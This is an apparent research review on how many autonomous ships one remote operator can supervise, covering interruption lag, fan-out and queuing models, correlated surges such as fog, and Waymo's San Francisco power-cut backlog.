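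Altmann and Trafton explain the lag with a theory called memory for goals. A goal here is an intention to do something, such as returning ship A to its route once it is past the tanker. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Activation rises when the person thinks of the goal and decays when they don't. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a formula that works for periods of up to a few tens of seconds:

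activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the operator has retrieved the goal from memory, and T is the number of seconds since the goal was formed. Suppose the operator thinks of the goal for ship A eight times in its first 16 seconds. Its activation is then ln(8/4), or 0.69. After 20 seconds on ship B without a thought for ship A, the activation of ship A's goal has fallen to ln(8/6), or 0.29. If the operator formed a goal for ship B 16 seconds ago and has thought of it eight times, its activation is 0.69, so the operator will keep acting on it even after ship A is back on the screen.

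Something on the display then has to remind the operator of the plan for ship A. This reminder, known in the theory as priming, adds to the goal's activation. Andrews (2009) points out that a reminder works only if the person connected it with the goal before the interruption. Rehearsing the goal also helps. Thinking of ship A four more times during those 20 seconds would bring the goal's activation back to ln(12/6), or 0.69, but would take attention from ship B during an emergency.

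### What makes the lag longer

Longer interruptions increase the lag, though only up to a point. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, asked students to program a simulated video recorder and repeatedly switched them to following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. Results from 11 students, with interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds, closely fitted this curve:

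lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189 × ln(interruption in seconds)

That gives 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.8 seconds after 58 seconds. The curve began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. The students also resumed with the wrong step more often after longer interruptions, about 2 per cent of the time after 3 seconds compared with 10 per cent after 38 or 58 seconds.

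In a further experiment, Monk and colleagues found that more demanding interruptions also led to longer lags, as the theory predicts, because they leave less capacity for rehearsal. An emergency on another ship is a very demanding interruption, so it would probably lead to a longer lag than a routine one.

A warning gives people time to prepare for an interruption. Trafton and colleagues gave eight of their 17 participants, all staff at a naval research laboratory, an eight-second warning before each interruption. These eight resumed their task faster than the nine who had no warning, although those nine improved with practice. Altmann and Trafton compared warnings of two, four, six and eight seconds, with the game either visible or blanked out during the warning. Keeping the game visible clearly helped only with the eight-second warning, and the benefit across all four lengths fell just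 short of statistical significance. An operator who has a minute to save ship B can hardly use eight seconds of it to memorise the plan for ship A.

Reminders can also go out of date. In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006), people solved a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. Preparing before an interruption helped them resume, but they were slower if the visual cues had changed when they returned. At sea, the cues nearly always change. When the operator returns to ship A, the tanker that was ahead may be alongside, and a ferry may have come out from behind it.

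All of these measurements come from laboratory tasks. The tank game and the radar screen are based on command-and-control work, but the participants were students and research staff, and none of the experiments tested working drone or ship operators. Players also found the tank game much as they had left it, whereas a ship's situation keeps changing while the operator is attending to another ship. A lag of two to four seconds is therefore best treated as a minimum. Most of the 16 seconds assumed for returning to ship A is for finding out what has changed.

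Some studies have found that interruptions do not slow people down overall, and in one, office workers finished sooner when interrupted. Altmann and Trafton suggest that measures of overall time miss the disruption because people can make up time between interruptions. Making up time later does not help an operator who has 60 seconds and needs the time during the interruption itself.

### Commands to the wrong ship

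The most alarming error in the table is sending a command to the wrong ship. Ramos, in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, broke an operator's job into tasks and looked for ways each could fail. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, list this error among the 22 Ramos identified. Some of Arholm's participants made it in the simulator.

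An operator can also choose the right ship but confuse its situation with that of the previous ship. The experts and experienced mariners whom Man and Persson interviewed consistently named this "carryover effect" as a hidden risk. An operator supervising electric ferries, for example, might think a ferry's battery is nearly full because the previous ferry's was. Operators can mix up routes, traffic and alarms in the same way.

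Memory for goals suggests why both errors are likely just after a switch. The goal for the previous ship is recent and still highly active, and similar displays may bring the wrong ship's plan to mind. The laboratory experiments did not test this because the tank game and the radar screen looked too different to confuse. A bold ship name or a distinctive colour on every screen could help, provided the control window changes along with the other screens.

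If the operator sends a command to the wrong ship, ship B gets no help and another ship makes a manoeuvre that nobody planned. In the example, the operator would have six seconds to notice the mistake, select ship B and send the command again, but the last two steps alone take nine seconds. Asking the operator to confirm the ship's name before each command would add a second or two and might well be worth the delay, although people can learn to click through a confirmation without reading it.

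None of these studies reports the rate of wrong-ship commands per switch. A centre could find out from its own simulator logs by counting commands that the operator cancels or reverses within a few seconds, then checking which ship the operator meant.

### How long does it take to rebuild the picture?

*Situation awareness recovery* means reassessing a ship's surroundings after attending to something else. It takes more work than remembering a plan, because all three levels of the operator's awareness may be out of date and new vessels may have arrived since the last check.

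No experiment described here measured that recovery separately for an operator switching from another ship. The closest evidence is how long people take to assume control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. ("Takeover" here includes cases where the automation requests help.) The table lists this alongside the laboratory lags and the roughly three minutes that the captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues recalled needing in an emergency.

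| Evidence | Setting | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | Laboratory, video recorder task | First action after an interruption of 3 to 58 seconds | 1.2 to 1.8 s |
| Altmann and Trafton | Laboratory, tank game | First action after an interruption of 30 to 45 seconds | 3.8 s |
| Shyshova and colleagues, cited by Christensen and colleagues | Experiments on automated inland vessels | Taking control in a simplified scenario | More than 20 s |
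| Wróbel and colleagues | Captains' recollections of crewed ships | Reaching the bridge and understanding an emergency | About 3 min |

An operator switching ships probably falls between the last two rows, because they don't have to walk anywhere but still have another ship's traffic in mind. The 25 seconds assumed for rebuilding a picture of ship B's situation is therefore near the low end of the range. If rebuilding it took a minute, the command to ship B would go out 29 seconds too late.

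Hiring more experienced people may not shorten this time much. Wróbel and colleagues found practically no correlation between captains' experience and the time they said they needed.

### Twenty seconds with three ferries

Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing how switching affects a takeover. They analysed data from the 32-person experiment that Veitch and colleagues also reported. Participants supervised simulated passenger ferries, each 8.4 metres long, crossing a canal at 3 knots. A ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which put it in the path of a second, and the participant had to take control before the second boat hit it.

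With one ferry, participants could stay in the main view throughout. With three, they had to switch that view between ferries, work out which one was in danger and then take over. The table shows the share of participants who took control in time.

| Time available | One ferry, with warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, with warning | Three ferries, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
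| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One would expect this pattern if switching takes up a large part of 20 seconds and a smaller part of 60. But the percentages probably come from only four people each. On that assumption, seven of eight participants with one ferry succeeded at 20 seconds, compared with three of eight with three ferries. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time. However, Cheng and colleagues found a significant difference in takeover times between the one-ferry and three-ferry conditions (p = 0.035).

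The paper's counts of late takeovers also don't quite match. With four people in each cell, the table implies six, but the paper elsewhere reports ten sessions in which the collision came first.

A larger problem, which also affects the results Veitch and colleagues reported, is that participants with three ferries had 15 other boats to monitor, while those with one had fewer than ten. The worse performance with three ferries could therefore come partly from the heavier traffic. The experiment shows that the whole job was harder, but it can't isolate the effect of switching.

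A minute may still be too short, despite the perfect score at 60 seconds. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate if it was in time and both boats were still farther away than the combined length of ferry and boat, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover is 69 per cent with 60 seconds and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. The participants had also been monitoring ferries that steered themselves, so they did not have to make another vessel safe first, whereas the operator of ship A does.

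### Starting before the ship asks for help

If operators take too long to regain awareness of a ship, they could start earlier. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes a continuous risk assessment that would prompt them to start, ideally before the ship needs a command. The proposal is for a centre where several operators share many ships that rarely need help. Nobody can watch every ship at once, so an operator's awareness of each one rises and falls as their attention moves.

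In the example, a prompt 30 seconds before ship B's request would give the operator 90 seconds instead of 60. The command would still take 54 seconds, leaving 36 seconds to spare.

Early prompts take attention away from other ships, and many of the risks they flag will go away without help. Suppose nine prompts in ten need no action, and the operator spends 46 seconds on each prompt selecting the ship, reassessing its situation and returning to the previous one. Ten prompts would then take nearly eight minutes away from other ships for every one that needs action. An operator with spare time could handle that, but one who is already guiding ship A might be better off without most of the prompts.

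The TNO paper announces a demonstration with a robotic container-handling system in MOSES, a European research project on short-sea shipping. It appears that no one has published a test of whether continuous risk assessment speeds up recovery. The warning in the ferry experiment is only loosely comparable to continuous assessment, because it came only when the dangerous encounter began.

Christensen and colleagues instead make the operator's delay less dangerous. Their AI model uses the ship's camera image to choose a cautious short manoeuvre, or to hold the ship in place, until the operator takes over. They tested the sequence from alert to operator control with a single vessel in a harbour. This could extend a 60-second window if a safe manoeuvre exists, but a large ship in a narrow channel may have nowhere to wait.

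### Making fewer switches

Calling a colleague to help ship B would let the first operator stay with ship A, but the colleague would still have to work out ship B's situation from scratch. On the assumed times, the colleague would send the command after 46 seconds instead of 54, provided they were free and noticed the alarm at once. If the first operator took ship B and the colleague took ship A, both would have to switch.

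Longer-lasting commands can also reduce the number of switches. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of guiding simulated driverless cars through roadworks. At the default zoom, getting one car through took at least ten inputs if the operator drew the path with the mouse, seven if they placed waypoints and three if they chose from paths the system offered. The 23 participants, who handled up to four cars at once, preferred choosing a path and resolved the fewest requests when drawing one.

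Operators face the same choice with ships as with cars in roadworks, although cars are a poor guide to how long a ship needs. An operator who steers ship B by hand has to stay with it or keep coming back, while one who approves a complete route around the traffic can return to ship A sooner, as long as the route remains safe without further help. Models of how many vehicles one person can handle often include switching as a delay, and the total delay depends on how many times the operator has to return to each vehicle.

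## Can a formula predict how many ships one person can supervise?

A formula can give a rough upper limit on the number of ships, but it can't show that a number below the limit is safe. The best-known formula comes from research on ground robots. It uses how long a vehicle can go without attention and how long the operator must spend on it each time, and for ships both figures are still mostly guesswork.

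### Neglect time and interaction time

A robot's performance eventually falls if nobody attends to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, draw this as a curve that declines with the time since the operator last paid attention. Neglect time (NT), their measure of the robot's "neglect tolerance", is how long performance takes to drop to the lowest acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up.

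Together these give the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, which is IT / (IT + NT). A robot that needs ten minutes of attention and then runs for 50 takes up 10/60, or one-sixth. Six such robots take up all of the operator's time, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is six:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into the time a robot can run unattended. While one robot runs unattended for 50 minutes, the operator can fit in five ten-minute interactions with other robots. The "+ 1" counts the first robot.

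Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing a robot, working out its situation, planning what it should do and giving it the command. They suspect that working out the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. For an operator supervising several ships, this step means rebuilding the traffic picture after each switch from one ship to another.

The two times also affect each other. A robot that accepts very detailed instructions may run for longer, but the operator needs longer to write them. A shipping company could face the same problem if it asked operators to enter a contingency plan for every leg of a voyage.

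### MUNIN's timetable in the formula

With MUNIN's ten-minute checks, each ship goes 50 minutes of every hour without attention, so the fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6, which leaves the operator no spare time. With the five-minute checks in the other account of the routine, the fan-out is 55/5 + 1 = 12, and six ships would take up half of the operator's time.

Neither result is evidence for MUNIN's ratio, which began as a planning assumption. Checking six ships for ten minutes each takes an hour, which leaves each ship unchecked for 50 minutes, so putting those times into the formula just gives six again. The ratio holds only if a ship can really go 50 minutes without a check. The formula would give 13 ships if each could go two hours, but only three if each could go 20 minutes.

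One could also define neglect time as the time until a ship sends a request for help. Suppose each ship sends one every 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, and the operator needs 12 minutes to deal with it. The formula then gives 43,200/12 + 1 = 3,601 ships. That would work only if each request arrived just as the operator finished the last one, with no break for the whole watch.

### Adding the time that vehicles wait

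In practice, vehicles often have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT has two parts. The first is the time a drone waits in a queue when the operator knows it needs help but is busy with another drone. The second is the time it waits when the operator has lost awareness of the situation and doesn't realise it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the time the operator spends solving the problem as part of IT.

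Five minutes of waiting would cut MUNIN's figure from six ships to 50/(10 + 5) + 1 = 4.3, or four in practice. With five-minute checks, the same wait would cut the figure from 12 to 55/(5 + 5) + 1 = 6.5.

To measure how long vehicles wait, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, mostly officers or officer cadets, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. After selecting a drone that needed help, participants took 82 seconds on average to give it a solution. Waits in queues averaged 35 seconds, and waits caused by participants' lost awareness averaged 264 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of these three times combined in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

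Cummings and Mitchell counted time as lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the participant was doing nothing, so some of that time may have been silent thinking. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the times in seconds don't transfer well to other jobs. But the proportions suggest that a company could shorten its queues and most of the waiting would remain.

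Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support participants had. The smallest drop was in the group whose drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another group had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work. These participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were currently doing. A planning tool for a remote operation centre could easily have the same effect.

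The revised formula also has a weakness, because it can count the same minutes twice. If ship B waits five minutes while the operator is busy with ship A, those minutes count as interaction time for A and are also added to B's total. Cummings and Mitchell include them because B performs below standard while it waits. That is reasonable, but the result is no longer a simple sum of the operator's minutes. They describe it as a more conservative upper limit that isn't meant to predict exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

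Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the formula is supposed to find. Each person in this experiment supervised four drones. With eight, the waits would probably have been longer, so a company can't measure waiting time with a small fleet and use it to justify a large one.

### Utilisation limits and simulation

A simpler correction is to leave the operator some free time. A fan-out of six assumes the operator is busy 100 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Applying that limit means multiplying the original fan-out by 0.7.

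| | Ten-minute checks | Five-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 50 min | 55 min |
| Fan-out | 6 | 12 |
| Fan-out with five minutes of waiting | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Fan-out with a 70 per cent limit on utilisation | 4.2 | 8.4 |

With ten-minute checks, both corrections give about four ships. The agreement is partly luck, since a wait of two minutes would have given 5.2. Staying below 70 per cent doesn't make a watch safe either, because an operator whose average workload is under the limit can still be overloaded for a short time. The limit is more useful for ruling out numbers of ships that are too high. A plan that keeps operators busy for 90 per cent of a routine hour exceeds it even when nothing goes wrong.

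Discrete-event simulation, which models a queue on a computer, shows how long each ship waits. The program keeps a list of events, such as requests for help and the ends of checks, and jumps from each event to the next. Suppose the operator starts a ten-minute check of ship A at 10:00. Ship C sends a request for help at 10:04 and ship E sends one at 10:15, and each request takes 12 minutes of the operator's time. If the operator finishes the check first, C waits six minutes, until 10:10. The operator is then busy with C until 10:22, so E waits seven minutes.

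If the operator drops the check as soon as C calls, C doesn't wait at all and E waits one minute. Changing the operator's priorities has removed nearly all of the waiting, with the same ships and the same problems. No version of the fan-out formula would show this. A program can simulate thousands of watches, with requests arriving at random, and count how many waits exceed the critical time window.

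However, a simulated operator notices every request immediately unless the programmer adds a delay. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators' failure to notice requests caused far more waiting than queues did, so a simulation of queues alone would have left out most of the waiting. The programmer also needs realistic figures for how often ships need help and how long each problem takes.

Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator supervises a mixed team of aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. But the mission is to protect an asset and attack several enemies at the same time, so the timings would be of little use for predicting the workload of supervising a bulk carrier on a two-week crossing.

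### How well do the predictions match what people can do?

The formula is good at predicting what makes supervision easier. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, using up to 18 robots each. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35 per cent obstacles | Fan-out, 22 per cent obstacles |
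|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

As the formula predicts, people could use more robots when the robots were more capable or the maze was clearer. Making the simplest robots three times as fast cut fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. A ship that slows down in difficult waters likewise gives its operator more time, if slowing down is safe.

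Even in the best case, half of the 18 robots were standing still. That does no harm in a maze, but an operator supervising 18 ships can't leave nine of them waiting for instructions.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by placing robots at random and timing how long each kept making progress. This consistently gave longer times than they saw in use, because people stepped in early when they noticed a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. Arholm's participants did much the same with ships. A company that works out neglect time from its software's specifications will therefore probably overestimate it.

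Crandall and colleagues compared predictions with results more directly. In tests with 13 people, they measured how quickly robots' performance fell without attention and recovered with it, then predicted how long a team of three robots would take to collect nine goals. A separate group of 24 people did the task. The predictions were close in simple mazes but much too pessimistic in complex ones when most of the robots had little autonomy.

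Any robot could collect any goal, so operators reduced their workload by spreading the robots out and ignoring those with no goal nearby. This broke the formula's assumption that robots are independent, in a way that helped the operators. An operator supervising ships can't do this, because a ship off Brazil can't take over the voyage of one in the Channel.

The drone experiment is a weaker test of the formula than its precise percentages suggest. Every participant supervised four drones, so Cummings and Mitchell could not check whether people would fail at the limit the formula predicted for them. Only three people used each type of decision support. However, the revised formula did identify the group that was struggling with four drones, which the original formula had failed to do.

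Researchers can also test operators with larger fleets instead of using a formula. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise building inspections with up to 15 simulated drones. When tested on their awareness of the situation, the pilots could keep track of it with five to ten drones. Beyond that, they mostly stopped following the fleet and reacted to alerts. A formula that assumes fixed times for each drone can't account for this change.

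The range of five to ten cannot be applied to ships, because these drones followed planned routes around buildings and flew home by themselves when their batteries ran low.

### One person and 100 robots

The largest number comes from a US military research programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can. They base this on a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which one person wearing a virtual-reality headset commanded small drones and ground vehicles searching a mock town. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100.

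Two people took turns as commander. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Software used these data to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100 every five seconds. Adams and colleagues classed estimates of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached that level, which amounts to about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates.

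The overload was concentrated in a few busy periods. On the day official visitors watched, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and 16 per cent of estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. The longest unbroken stretch of overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came shortly after the visitors left, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. Either of the critical time windows that Veitch and colleagues used could fit entirely within such a stretch.

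The estimates may also have missed some peaks in workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. That average couldn't rise when 70 vehicles took off together, and one commander rated visual demand the biggest part of the job. Stress, on the other hand, seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The noise meter also failed for much of the exercise, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

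Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so an ordinary operator might manage far fewer vehicles.

The single operator also had help from people who set out the vehicles, changed their batteries and watched for hazards in the field. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another swarm team in the same programme, lists five roles, including a commander who sets the plan, an operator who turns it into instructions and an engineer responsible for the swarm's technical condition.

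The commanders at Fort Campbell didn't supervise the vehicles one by one, either. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander picks a "play", like an American football quarterback, and adjusts it slightly. The commander might order a search of a building and let the software choose which drones to send. On the visitors' day, the opening plan contained eight such orders for the whole swarm, so the commander was in some ways managing eight jobs. A ship operator can likewise give one order to a whole fleet when setting fuel policy, but not when three ships are in three different straits.

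The biggest difference is that the exercise could succeed despite losing many vehicles, while a shipping company would consider a voyage a failure if it lost even one vessel that way. Simulated enemies and explosives disabled large numbers of vehicles in the exercise, many before they got far into the town, but the commander sent more and the mission continued.

### Why ships don't fit the formula well

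A ship's neglect time changes with the traffic around it. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose every ship needs ten-minute checks, but a ship near the coast can go only 15 minutes between them, while ships in open water can go 50. The coastal ship then passes the test only if the operator has no more than one other ship, because checking two others would take 20 minutes.

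The operator can do better by returning to the coastal ship between checks of the others. Three ten-minute checks of the coastal ship and one ten-minute check of each of three ocean ships take exactly an hour. With these invented times, then, bringing one ship close to the coast reduces the operator's limit from six ships to four.

An average neglect time also hides the dangerous cases. Suppose ships can usually go 50 minutes without attention but, once in every 100 hours of sailing, something happens that needs action within five minutes. Six ships do a total of 48 hours of sailing in an eight-hour watch, so this would happen about every second watch. An operator who relied on hourly checks would usually respond too late. With five minutes instead of 50, the formula gives 5/10 + 1 = 1.5, so the operator could safely supervise only one ship. A company could justify more only if the automation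 reliably raised an alarm in such cases or could keep the ship safe by itself.

The formula also treats the vehicles' needs as unrelated, but a storm, a satellite failure or a faulty software update can affect several ships together. At Fort Campbell, the communications network kept failing for the first hour and a half of one shift. Restarting the network each time meant restarting all the vehicles too, and none could deploy early in the shift. Those vehicles were on the ground, but a fleet at sea would have kept moving.

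Interaction time depends on the equipment. When Olsen and Wood gave people a lower-resolution screen, which made them scroll around the maze, the effort of dealing with each robot rose by 25 to 46 per cent. An increase of that size would lengthen a ten-minute check to between 12.5 and 14.6 minutes and reduce the number of ships per operator in MUNIN from six to between 4.4 and 5.

Software meant to help the supervisor can also take up time. In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) built an automated assistant for one person supervising a team of underground robots, usually four to six. The first version reminded the supervisor what to do next, but the supervisor had to start and confirm most tasks in the assistant. Just preparing and deploying four robots involved about 60 tasks. The researchers redesigned the assistant to do more of them automatically.

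Interaction time probably rises with the number of ships, because the operator has more ships to choose from and tell apart. Suppose a check takes five minutes plus half a minute for each ship in the fleet, and each ship can go 50 minutes alone. Someone who measured interaction time with one ship would get 5.5 minutes and predict a limit of ten ships. But with seven ships a check takes 8.5 minutes, so checking the other six takes 51 minutes, which is longer than the seventh can go alone, and the limit is therefore six.

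### Measuring the two times for ships

The main simulator studies of ship supervision don't include these measurements. Arholm and Veitch and colleagues recorded how operators reacted and performed in emergencies. This covers only part of an interaction and doesn't show how long a ship could have gone unattended. Zhang and colleagues say MUNIN produced findings on how to estimate operators' workload, but its ten-minute check is a planned time, not a measured one.

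Researchers could adapt the method used by Crandall and colleagues, who kept people busy with another task for a set period before letting them return to the robot. In a ship simulator, operators could work on one ship while another sailed unattended for 5, 10, 20 or 40 minutes. Researchers would record how often the unattended ship left its route or came too close to another vessel, and how long the operator then took to understand the situation and correct it. They would need to repeat this in open water and in heavy traffic, with several fleet sizes, and publish the shortest neglect times as well as the average.

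They would also have to choose the lowest acceptable performance, which is harder for ships than for robots. Crandall and colleagues compared different ways of controlling a robot while it averaged about 30 per cent of its best possible progress. For a ship, the standard has to be a level of risk, such as how often it may pass within half a mile of another vessel, and a stricter standard will shorten the neglect time.

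## What happens when several ships need help at once?

The operator helps one ship while the others wait. The wait is usually short when calls overlap by chance, and a free colleague can often take over a waiting ship. But if fog or another shared cause means every ship needs help at once, the last one may wait more than an hour, and colleagues are probably just as busy. The fan-out formula doesn't fit either case well because it assumes that ships need help one at a time.

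### Overlaps by chance

The length of a queue depends on how often requests come in (the arrival rate) and how long the operator spends on each (the service time). Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, give the example of robots that send 20 requests an hour, each needing five minutes. The operator can deal with only 12, so the queue grows by eight every hour. Requests have to wait even when the operator has plenty of time overall, because they don't arrive evenly.

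Suppose six ships each need 15 minutes of help once every 12 hours, at random times. The operator gets a request every two hours on average and is busy for an eighth of the time. When a ship calls, the chance that the operator is already helping one of the other five is 5 × 15/720, or 10.4 per cent. Calls therefore overlap roughly once every 19 hours, or about twice in every five eight-hour watches.

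The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of ships. It leaves out the rare cases in which a third ship joins the queue by chance.

| Ships | Time the operator is busy | Calls that overlap | Time between overlaps | Longest wait if all ships call together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 96 hours | 30 min |
| 6 | 13% | 10% | 19 hours | 75 min |
| 12 | 25% | 23% | 4.4 hours | 165 min |

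If every job takes 15 minutes, a ship that calls while the operator is busy waits between zero and 15 minutes, or 7.5 minutes on average. The average wait is longer when job lengths vary, because a call is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. If half the jobs took five minutes and half took 25, the average job would still take 15 minutes, but the average wait for a ship that called during a job would rise to 10.8 minutes.

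### Why the average wait misleads

In the six-ship example, almost one call in ten would get help too late if the critical time window were 60 seconds, even if the operator understood each situation instantly. Nine calls in ten don't wait at all, but nearly every overlapping call waits longer than a minute. The mean wait across all calls is only about 47 seconds because it includes the calls that don't wait, so a mean shorter than the window doesn't show that every ship gets help in time.

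The outcome depends on how long the ships can wait. The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues recalled having about five minutes to spare in their most stressful calls. With that margin, operators would answer two-thirds of the overlapping calls too late, or about 7 per cent of all calls. With 20 minutes to spare, an overlap between two ships would do no harm. A centre should therefore record the share of calls that operators answer within the time each ship can wait, as well as the mean wait.

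### One cause, many calls

Now suppose fog makes all six ships call together. The first gets help at once, and the others wait 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 minutes. Even with 20 minutes to spare, four of the six would be too late. For any number of ships and operators, the longest wait is:

longest wait = (ships ÷ operators, rounded up, − 1) × service time

If the calls were independent, all six ships would call within the same 15 minutes about once in 58,000 years. A staffing model based on independent calls would therefore give this surge almost no probability, even though fog in one strait could cause it.

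The surge would barely show in the centre's averages either. If fog like this came once every 30 days, it would add 90 minutes of work to the ordinary calls. Utilisation would rise from 12.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the mean wait from 47 to 83 seconds.

Fog is one of several causes that can affect many ships together. Most of them also make each ship harder to help.

| Cause | Ships affected | Effect on the operator's work |
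|---|---|---|
| Fog | Those in the same area | Cameras show less, so each ship takes longer |
| Heavy traffic | Those in the same strait or port approach | More vessels to follow and more radio calls |
| Satellite-navigation interference | Those in the same region | Positions on the chart may be wrong |
| Lost data link | Those on the same network | The operator can't see or command the ships |
| Software fault | Those with the same version, wherever they are | The ship's own fallback may have the same fault |

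If fog lengthened each job from 15 minutes to 25, the last of the six ships would wait just over two hours.

In August 2025 a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network cut communications with two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Extra operators using the same network could not have helped. Nobody appears to have published a comparable case of fog or satellite-navigation interference affecting several uncrewed ships under one operator.

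Several ships needing help at once could overload a remote operation centre's data link as well as its operator. A ship that needs no help can send short status messages, but one in trouble may have to send live video and full instrument readings. The Navy ran into a data link problem in April 2025, when Starlink struggled to carry the data for several boats and flying drones at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

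Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco sent a surge of requests for help to remote agents on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge caused a backlog of requests, and the delays added to the congestion.

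Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, a more detailed timeline. Some lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 17:00, requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55.

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. These figures overstate the effect of the dark traffic lights, because they include stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves.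 Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. That figure is from February 2026, two months after the power cut. It is a poor guide to ship ratios because the agents don't monitor particular cars but share a pool of requests, each of which usually takes seconds. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage. Records of ordinary days would be little help in predicting the demand during a citywide power cut.

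Outsiders can't work out how many requests it took to overwhelm the agents, because Waymo's account to the regulator gives neither the request rate nor the number of agents on duty that day. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed how often their remote staff intervene.

Waymo adopted the confirmation rule early on, when its deployment was smaller, and believes it worked well in smaller power cuts. With more cars on the road, the same cautious rule produced far more requests at once. A shipping company could make the same mistake by programming its ships to request confirmation whenever visibility falls below a set distance. That might work with two ships, but with 60 it could cause a surge of requests whenever fog came in.

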